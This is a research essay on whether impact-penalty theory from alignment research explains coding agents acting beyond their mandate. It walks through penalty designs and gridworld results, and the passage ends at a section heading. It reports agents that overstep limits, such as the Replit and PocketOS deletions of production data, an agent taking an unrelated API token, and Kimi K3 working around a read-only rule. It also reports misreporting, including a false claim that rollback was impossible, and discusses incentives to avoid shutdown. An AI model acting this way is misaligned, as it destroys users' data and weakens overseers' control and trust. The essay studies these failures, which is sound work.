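# Do impact penalties explain why coding agents overreach?

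## What would it mean for an impact penalty to explain overreach?

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI system's reward in proportion to how much the system changes the world, or how many options it closes off. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have developed several versions since the mid-2010s, mostly for imaginary robots and small simulated worlds. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it judges a task done. Since 2025, users and developers have documented such agents deleting, installing and rewriting things without being asked. OpenAI reports in the system card for its GPT-5.6 models that they go beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still at low absolute rates.

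The theory predicts that a system with a narrow goal will damage whatever the goal leaves out. These cases seem to fit it well, since they involve systems with narrow goals doing damage. Whether they really do depends on how the agents work, which of their actions count as overreach, and what "explain" means.

### How a coding agent acts

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex handles a request, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness, which is the software around the model, first builds a prompt from the user's request, a list of tools, the current working directory and some instructions about permissions. The model replies with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt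 and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model replies with a message and no further tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls in one turn.

The model therefore learns about the machine only from the prompt and from what its commands print. Permissions are also set partly through text. Codex's prompt lists the folders the agent may write to and tells the model when to ask the user before running a command. A sandbox (an enforced restriction on files and network access) backs up these instructions for Codex's own shell tool, but tools from other suppliers must enforce their own limits.

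Many harnesses also use permission prompts, which pause the agent until the user approves an action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long did this by default for commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of the prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the prompts for most subscribers with an automated classifier that blocks actions it rates as dangerous. Other settings remove the checks altogether. Ji, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) that only the agent's own judgment can then prevent an instruction from leading to an irreversible side effect.

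### The vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A robot has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list everything a robot might ruin. The paper concludes that an objective covering only one part of the environment implicitly gives the rest no weight, so the agent may disrupt the rest for even a tiny gain on its task.

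Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. Here, the term similarly means a change to the world that the task did not require.

An impact penalty replaces the endless list with one general charge for change. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the form that most proposals share, which in slightly simplified notation is:

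$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

$R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote down, and $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$. The baseline $b_t$ is a comparison state, such as the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. $d$ measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

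An example with invented numbers shows how the weight $\lambda$ changes the robot's behavior. Suppose delivering the box earns 1 point, going around the vase loses 0.02 points for the delay, a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1, and the moved box counts as 0.5. With $\lambda$ at zero, the robot goes through the vase. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.02, it goes around. Once $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 2, the penalty for moving the box exceeds the reward for delivering it, so the best policy is to stand still.

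Lindner and colleagues split the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the environment. Designers think hard about the task, so they usually get that part roughly right. They make most of their mistakes in the environment part, which has to cover everything else that could happen. A penalty on change is a coarse substitute for the environment part. It should track what people care about because it assumes they have already arranged the world to suit themselves. A software project fits that assumption tolerably well, since somebody put most of the files there for a reason, but it also collects a good deal of junk.

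### What counts as overreach

Side effects are about what the task required. Complaints about coding agents are usually about what the user allowed. Call the set of actions a user has authorised, openly or by implication, the mandate. Overreach is then an action outside the mandate that changes something or reads something sensitive, taken while pursuing the user's task. The definition follows Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, who call such actions "overeager" and write the condition for an action $op$ as

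$$op \notin A \;\wedge\; (\text{op writes something} \;\vee\; \text{op reads from a sensitive location})$$

where $A$ is the authorised set and the sensitive locations, such as SSH keys and shell history, are fixed beforehand.

Their running example is a casual request to tidy a directory of five files. Two are project files, two are trash (`scratch.tmp` and `.DS_Store`), and the fifth, `.env.old`, is the only copy of the production credentials. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents that Qu and colleagues tried destroyed `.env.old`.

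The limits of an agent's mandate are often debatable because users leave so much unsaid. Ji and colleagues, borrowing from a US government standard for access control, note that a request can be vague about the action, its object, or the environment in which it takes effect. OpenAI, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, expects agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Anthropic's classifier is much stricter. It treats whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not license a batch deletion. The same log of actions will therefore contain more overreach by Anthropic's standard than by OpenAI's.

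Overreach and side effects overlap, but each can occur without the other. An agent that runs a test suite may leave behind temporary files that the task didn't strictly need, but few users would mind. An agent that reads a colleague's access token has overreached without changing anything. The difficult case for the theory is a forbidden action that the task requires. Lim and Neo (2026) set up this case in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, where the requested feature needs an edit to a particular read-only file. Unlike a vase that an agent can go around, unlocking the file is on the only direct route to what the user asked for, and it is objectionable because nobody gave permission.

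Three other kinds of trouble need keeping apart from overreach:

- **Failing the task.** An agent that deletes both the trash and the credentials has completed the clean-up, and a benchmark that scores completion would pass it. An agent that writes a bug into the file it was supposed to edit has failed within its mandate.
- **Obeying a planted instruction.** In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a web page or file and the agent starts serving the attacker's task.
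- **Pursuing a goal of its own.** Lim and Neo contrast overreach with scheming and sabotage, where a model works towards ends that diverge from the user's.

Anthropic also distinguishes an overeager agent, which takes more initiative than the user would approve of, from one that makes an honest mistake by misjudging the blast radius, meaning how far the damage would spread and how hard it would be to undo. Both count as overreach here because the definition depends on the action and the mandate. The agent's beliefs are relevant to what causes overreach.

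### Three senses of "explain"

The claim that impact penalties explain overreach might be a diagnosis that coding agents overreach for the same reason the robot breaks the vase, because the objective omits the rest of the world. Lindner and colleagues limit their theory to side effects that would persist even if an oracle supplied the best possible policy for the given reward, which provides a useful test. The reward is at fault if a perfect optimiser of it would still wipe the credentials, but something else is at fault if better knowledge would have saved them.

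The claim might instead be that the penalty identifies overreach, so that if we computed it for every action in an agent's log, the actions people object to should score highest. This could fail even if the diagnosis is correct, because rewriting forty files at the user's request changes a lot, while reading a password without permission changes nothing.

The claim might instead be that the penalty is a remedy, meaning that adding it reduces overreach while the agent still gets its work done. Task success has to be part of the test because an agent can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trained agents on a penalty with no reward for the outcome, and task success fell to zero in every run for this reason.

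A remedy can also work without addressing the cause of the problem. Speed limiters on lorries make crashes less deadly even when a driver's poor eyesight caused the crash. So evidence that an impact penalty reduces overreach is weaker support for the theory than it looks.

### The candidate causes

| Candidate cause | How it would produce overreach | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified objective | The training reward or the user's instruction leaves out damage that people care about | Overreach falls when training penalises it |
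| Training for helpfulness | Training has favoured doing more for the user | Agents act when they should answer or ask |
| Missing knowledge | The agent does not know what its action will affect | Overreach falls when the agent can see the consequences |
| Misjudged permission | The agent treats an action as within the mandate when it is outside | Overreach falls when the user states the scope |

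Every row could explain why the agent deleted `.env.old`. Perhaps training never penalized the model for losing files, or perhaps it rewarded thoroughness. The agent may have lacked the information that this was the only copy, or it may have interpreted "tidy up" to include anything that looked old. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that change one factor at a time.

In the vase story, the cause is a **misspecified objective**, and the robot's reward is also its instructions. For a coding agent, the two are separate. A company trains the model on one objective, and months later a user types a request that the model has to interpret. Either can leave something out. A penalty in training does not fix a vague request, and habits from training remain even when the request is precise.

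Overreach may come from outcome-only training, which scores the final result, such as whether tests pass, and ignores how the agent got there. Li and Shi compared outcome-only training with training that also penalised destructive commands, using a benchmark of shell tasks. With the penalty, harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, at similar task success. However, the model was small and rarely solved the tasks. The penalty also targeted recognisable bad commands, so it was closer to a list of specific harms to avoid than to a general penalty on change. Training against a habit should weaken it whatever its cause, so the result is weak evidence that outcome-only training causes overreach. A better test would measure whether overreach grows as outcome-only training proceeds.

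**Training for helpfulness** rewards responses that people rate as useful, which could teach a model that doing more is better. Lim and Neo tested the prediction in the table by continuing 100 real coding sessions with only "how" and "why" questions. Moonshot's model Kimi K3 went beyond read-only actions in 31 of them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 15. When asked how feasible something was, DeepSeek's model replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." The result fits an excess of helpfulness, but it fits misjudged permission just as well, since people do phrase requests as questions. In one run, Kimi K3 reasoned that the question "might be inviting a solution".

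An agent with **missing knowledge** can fail even when its objective is sound. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. Users wanted the cars to avoid hitting things, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. A coding agent that mistakes a shared server for a test machine also lacks relevant knowledge. Amodei and colleagues put such failures in a different category from the vase. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, recommends controlling side effects to protect against errors of execution, where the assistant may have understood the task perfectly well. An impact penalty that relies on the agent's own forecast is little use here,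 because the agent won't predict a penalty for damage it doesn't foresee.

**Misjudged permission** is the easiest cause to manipulate, since the experimenter only has to edit the prompt. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated the authorised scope. With GLM-4.6, overreach rose from 0% to 17.1% when they removed that statement. They had picked these scenarios by hand, and the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points once they varied other features of the task at random. A vague prompt is also a misspecified instruction, so this experiment cannot distinguish an agent that guesses wrongly about permission from one that assumes the user doesn't care about anything the prompt leaves out.

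Lim and Neo's test with a read-only file comes closer. With no stated rule, the three models they tested tried to get past the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, but they may have been innocently fixing what looked like a broken setting. Lim and Neo then added a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Two of the models stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one of those sessions, it acknowledged the "hard constraint" and concluded that it needed "to work around it".

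## How do the main impact penalties work?

As the vase example showed, an agent that maximizes its reward is indifferent to whatever the reward leaves out. The obvious fix is to penalize change in general, which requires a definition of "change". Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the distance between the current state and the initial one. They pointed out that an agent with this penalty would resist every change, including natural ones and those made by other people. The penalty would also depend on how the designer describes the world, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. Later proposals differ mainly in what they compare the world with and which differences they count.

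### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had very powerful systems in mind. A weak AI with the goal of filtering spam will sort messages, but a powerful one could achieve the same goal by shutting down the internet. They proposed giving the AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ is a penalty for impact, and $\mu$ sets how much the penalty matters. They put an upper limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so that no gain on the task could ever pay for an enormous impact.

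Their baseline is the world in which the AI never gets switched on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine that the switch-on signal travels through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal arrives, and $\neg X$ is the event that it does not. The AI should act so that the future looks much the same given $X$ as given $\neg X$.

Compared atom by atom, the two futures would always differ hugely. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each possible world $w$ by a long list of measurements, $V_w$, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is

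$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

where $P$ is the AI's own estimate of probability. The formula picks out the list of values whose probability depends most on whether the AI is on. With millions or billions of measurements, they hope, no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of them. Using probabilities also excuses accidents that nobody could foresee. If the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a close election because of the apricots, the AI still counts as low-impact.

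The paper contains no experiments, and much of it concerns how to get any useful work out of such a system. Lowering $\mu$ until the AI starts to act could take it straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein preferred to build in exceptions. In one of their examples, two AIs aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Each works out one coordinate on the assumption that the other AI is off, in which case the laser would miss and the answer would change nothing. Because both AIs are in fact on, the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

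### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a measure that a program could compute, at least in a small world. They treat the world as a set of states $\mathcal{S}$ that the agent's actions move it between. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

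Here $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the policy takes to get from $x$ to $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over chance events. The discount $\gamma_r$, a number above 0 and at most 1, makes distant states count as less reachable. With a discount of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

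A designer could simply penalize the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach. The trouble is that this penalty hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has to break eggs for an omelette would then have nothing further to lose by setting fire to the kitchen. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state:

$$d_{RR}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{y} \max\left(0,\ R(b_t; y) - R(s_t; y)\right)$$

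Here $s_t$ is the current state, $b_t$ is the baseline state, $y$ runs over all states, and $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The formula averages the loss of reachability across all states, and the zero inside the brackets prevents gains from offsetting losses.

A world of two vases, each intact or broken, has four states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. Breaking one vase puts two states out of reach, so with no discount the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both puts three out of reach, and the penalty is 0.75. The penalty grows with each broken vase, but each adds only half as much as the one before. With more vases, the tenth breakage would add about a thousandth.

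### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ alongside its real task. The agent does not pursue these extra goals. It only keeps track of how well it could pursue them, and loses reward when an action changes that:

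$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent could collect for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. Since the size of these values is arbitrary, Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a scaling term, which is usually the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals after doing nothing:

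$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \qquad\quad \text{total reward} = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

$R$ is the reward for the real task and $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose two auxiliary goals have values of 4 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and an action would change these to 1 and 7. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the scale is 10, so with $\lambda$ at 0.67 the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.27.

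The scaling term gives $\lambda$ a fairly clear meaning. In Turner and colleagues' test worlds, reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, so all the auxiliary values drop to zero. The penalty then equals the scale, and finishing the task is worth $1 - \lambda$, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest reading $\lambda$, loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be misspecified.

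The auxiliary goals can be random. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and broken equipment interferes with making anything the equipment could make. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals should therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the one the designer forgot to write down. AUP's central idea is this empirical assumption about how goals relate to one another.

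AUP also penalizes gains in ability, which relative reachability ignores. This is meant to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. If someone would switch the agent off when it does nothing, then avoiding shutdown greatly increases what it can achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that increase.

### Future tasks and the shared form

Two years after relative reachability, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to derive a penalty from a reason for caring about side effects. Their reason is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. An agent that breaks the vase today cannot put flowers in it tomorrow. They add a bonus to the reward:

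$$\text{bonus} = \beta\, D \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s_t, b_t)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $\beta$ sets how much future tasks matter. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and a smaller constant before that. In a world without chance events, $V_i = \gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, $n$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task $i$ from its current state $s_t$, and $n'$ is the number from the baseline state $b_t$.

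Because of the maximum, the bonus depends on the slower of the two. The agent gets a smaller bonus if it makes a future task harder than it would have been, but no extra bonus if it makes the task easier. Krakovna and colleagues show that in a world without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

AUP and relative reachability are also closer than their formulas suggest. In their earlier paper, Krakovna and colleagues write both as a weighted difference in values:

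$$d(s_t, b_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\left(V_x(b_t) - V_x(s_t)\right)$$

Here $x$ stands for each thing the designer wants to keep available, $V_x$ is how available it is, $w_x$ is its weight, and $f$ determines which differences count.

| | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ runs over | every state of the world | a chosen set of reward functions |
| $V_x$ measures | how easily the agent can reach the state | how much of that reward the agent can collect |
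| $w_x$ | one over the number of states | one over the number of reward functions |
| $f$ counts | losses only | losses and gains |

The weight for AUP in this table leaves out its scaling term. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of these methods, includes that term in the weight, but the structure is the same. Designers can mix the parts, for example by using relative reachability with a penalty on gains.

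### Three baselines and a vase

Each of these measures needs a baseline, and the choice turned out to cause much of the trouble.

**Starting state.** The simplest baseline is the world as the agent found it. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small model of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so an agent with this baseline can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. They call this interference, meaning that the agent stops changes it should leave alone.

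**Inaction.** The designer can instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to step in. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own useful work, which Krakovna and colleagues show with a vase on a conveyor belt:

1. The belt is carrying the vase towards the end, where it will fall and break. The agent's task is to take it off.
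2. The agent takes the vase off and collects its reward of 50 points.
3. In the baseline, where the agent did nothing, the vase breaks. The real world now differs from the baseline because the vase is intact, and the agent pays a penalty at every step while this lasts.
4. The agent puts the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks, the world matches the baseline again, and the penalty stops. The agent keeps its 50 points.

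Suppose each step away from the baseline costs 2 points and the episode lasts 20 steps. Keeping the vase safe throughout would earn the agent 50 − 40 = 10 points. Putting it back and letting it break is called offsetting. If that takes 4 steps, the agent earns 50 − 8 = 42 points.

Turner and colleagues' solution, **stepwise inaction**, compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent gets one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, at the same time as the reward. Standing still afterwards adds no penalty, because the alternative is also standing still. Putting the vase back would add a new penalty, so the agent leaves it where it is.

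This baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase *on* the belt. The comparison happens at the next step, when the vase is still intact. By the time the vase is about to break, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for a while, simulates doing nothing at all, and compares the two futures.

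Rollouts can leave an agent with no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' future-tasks paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it stays open, the wind will blow over a vase inside. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door. The broken vase is then the default outcome, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent goes to the shop and leaves the door open. With the ordinary inaction baseline, it would close the door.

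Closing the door is also a kind of offsetting, but a desirable one. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two kinds by whether the effect being undone is part of the task's purpose. The agent was supposed to save the vase on the belt, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. By the same reasoning, a coding agent should delete its own temporary files when it finishes, but should not revert the bug fix. Krakovna and colleagues suggest allowing all offsetting and writing the reward so that the agent receives reward for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to avoid shutdown, since it keeps receiving reward after the work is over. They conclude that the problem of offsetting is still unsolved.

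Doing nothing may also be a poor standard of safety. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that a driving agent with the stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since doing nothing would have led to a crash that spilled it anyway.

### The gridworld experiments

The original experiments date from 2018 to 2020. They used very simple agents that learned by trial and error, and none involved language models. Most took place in gridworlds, which are small boards where the agent moves one square at a time.

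Krakovna and colleagues combined each of the three baselines with three measures: plain unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They scored the results from 0 (the unwanted behavior) to 1 (the best possible behavior).

In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agent took the dish. They did almost perfectly with the other two baselines. In the vase world, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline, because the agent put the vase back. Every measure did well with the stepwise baseline. In a third world, a box blocked the agent's way. The agent could push it into a corner for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it aside. Plain unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, because both pushes were irreversible. Relative reachability and attainable utility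 led the agent to take the longer route.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so these two worlds test whether a penalty itself causes harm. Only the box world tests whether a penalty prevents harm. Krakovna and colleagues also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and they chose the penalty's weight using a score that reflected the designer's true preferences, which a designer facing the original problem would not have.

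Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds and 30 random auxiliary goals. In four, the agent should avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off-switch, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. In the fifth, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
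| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The lower rows show what each design choice contributes. AUP fails the vase test when it uses the inaction baseline, interferes with the pallet when it uses the starting-state baseline, and disables the off-switch when it penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains as well as losses, so the table is better evidence about those choices than about whether to measure goals or states.

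The AUP agents in the table planned ahead with a perfect model of the world. A version that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test because it could not look far enough ahead to detect the delayed effect of disabling the switch. Using random goals worked well, though. In the crate world, five were enough to stop the agent from wedging the crate.

The future-tasks experiments added a harder puzzle, in which the agent collects coins and can jam boxes against walls to reach them faster. With two boxes, an agent with no penalty and an agent rewarded for keeping its starting state reachable each caused two side effects per episode, while the future-tasks agent caused none. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but a neural network approximation reduced side effects from 3 per episode to about 1.

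### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, introduced a larger test and stated that relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent moves around the grid, creating and destroying cells. The grid has billions of possible states, and one careless move can set off changes that spread for a long time.

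In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran AUP in this game. The agent earned reward for building patterns of gray cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The reward ignored green cells, which made them the equivalent of the vase. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked without the agent.

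Using a random goal for every state was not feasible, so the agent used a single auxiliary goal that was built automatically. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how its actions affected its ability to raise that number. It then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty, this time without the scaling term.

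The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm run without a penalty and run with a simple penalty for every cell that differs from the starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | AUP's reward, compared with no penalty | The simple penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
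| Removing red cells | about 75% | about equal | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Building, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

AUP's result on the last task is the most impressive, because that environment changes by itself. The simple penalty works acceptably when the environment is static but fails when cells appear at random. AUP also let the agent push crates freely, since the agent could push them back.

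However, the results are uneven. In a separate set of runs on the first task with the same settings, AUP's side effects were just over half of those with no penalty, well above 28%. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to rise with the number of training levels. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, the reverse of the gridworld result, and Turner and colleagues could not say why. With a high enough penalty weight, the agent stopped moving.

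Oddly, adding a penalty increased the reward on two of the tasks. Turner and colleagues suspect that the AUP term may have helped the agent learn the task as well as discouraging damage. If so, the benefits in SafeLife do not come only from correcting a reward that left out the green cells.

### What the penalties were for

Some of this work concerns ordinary carelessness. Both papers by Krakovna and colleagues open with an agent that has to remove a computer virus and should avoid deleting files unnecessarily, which is close to what users complain about today. Armstong and Levinstein, by contrast, were trying to make a superintelligent system safe even if its goal was badly chosen, and Naiff and Goel write that the hope behind low-impact AI is to prevent an existential catastrophe.

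Turner's main concern was also catastrophe. In a 2018 LessWrong post under the name TurnTrout, Turner presented AUP as a way to make advanced agents accept shutdown and stop acquiring resources. A later note on the post calls power-seeking "the worst part of goal-directed agency" and describes AUP as having an agent penalize itself for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner argues that most goals give a capable agent reasons to gain power and avoid deactivation, and estimates about a 70% chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years unless the field changes course. Turner also concedes that the thesis offers no method that reliably prevents power-seeking.

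These aims shaped how AUP measures impact. It measures what the *agent* can still achieve, although users care about what they can still achieve themselves. Turner chose the agent's abilities partly because human goals are complicated to model, and partly because this choice led to better behavior in cases like the off-switch. It makes sense for an agent that might seize control, but it is less obviously right for one that deletes a file only its user needed.

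### What the methods assume

The exact versions need a known set of states. Relative reachability compares every state with every other, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical beyond gridworlds. AUP needs less because it only has to learn values for the chosen goals, but its penalty is meaningless until it has learned them. A coding agent works on a machine whose possible states nobody could list, and it sees only the small part that its commands print. Turner and colleagues noted that nobody had yet evaluated AUP in settings where the agent sees only part of the world.

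The methods also need an action that counts as doing nothing and a way to predict its effects. This may be easier for a coding agent than for a car, since stopping the agent usually doesn't harm the computer it runs on. It is harder when the agent stops halfway through a database migration.

The theory describes an agent that chooses actions to maximize its reward. The planning agents in the gridworlds did this, and they included the penalty when calculating each move. In SafeLife, the penalty affected the agent only through training. A coding agent fits the theory even less well, because its model finished training before the user's request arrived and doesn't calculate a reward when it writes the next command. To use an impact penalty, a developer would have to apply it during training or build it into the harness. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes AUP more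 flexible for these uses by replacing its learned values with arbitrary scoring functions.

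## What have coding agents done beyond their instructions, and how often?

The gridworld researchers knew what reward their agents were maximizing and could rerun any episode with one detail changed. For coding agents at work, the evidence is usually a user's account of something going wrong, sometimes backed by a log. Collections of ordinary session logs, by contrast, show the same agents causing a lot of annoyance but very little destruction.

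### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out an app-building agent from Replit, a company that also hosts apps. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which ruled out any change to the live system. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on Lemkin's social media posts, the agent still deleted the system's data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

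The agent already had an instruction not to proceed without human approval. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands and panicked when its queries came back empty. It also claimed that a rollback was impossible, which HackerNoon reports was untrue.

Few incidents breach a stated limit this plainly, but why the agent did it is much less clear. Empty results might have led it to think the database was broken or had no data left to lose. Missing knowledge would then partly explain the breach, but the only evidence for this is the agent's own statement that it panicked.

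### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. The fullest account of how it lost its database is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database,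 which customers were using.

The agent could have found out some of this beforehand. Railway's documentation warned that such a request would permanently delete the volume, as a Railway employee pointed out to another customer in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*. The agent later said it had not read the documentation on volumes or checked whether staging and production shared this one. It would have been harder to discover how much the token allowed. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab maintains that narrower tokens were available but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

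Reports disagree about what PocketOS lost. Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when the newest usable backup was three months old and customers were piecing together their bookings from payment records and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss". But Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, as Crane confirmed in a follow-up post that Tom's Hardware reproduces. Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data back. These later accounts are more reliable because both sides agree, and Crane had no reason to play down the loss, having already contacted lawyers.

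Railway keeps offsite disaster backups that users can't access, so for three days the deletion looked permanent to everyone except perhaps Railway's engineers. Railway has since given deletions made through its API the same 48-hour delay that its dashboard already had.

Crane and Abdelwahab both say that nobody asked the agent to delete anything, so this was overreach whatever the agent believed. Taking a token from an unrelated file was arguably overreach too. The agent seems to have made two separate mistakes. It treated deleting a volume as a reasonable way to fix a credentials problem, and it assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Better knowledge would have corrected the assumption and saved the production data, but the agent might still have deleted a staging volume that nobody had told it to touch.

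### Deleting the wrong thing

In three incidents between July and September 2026, the trouble lay mainly in what the agent's command hit.

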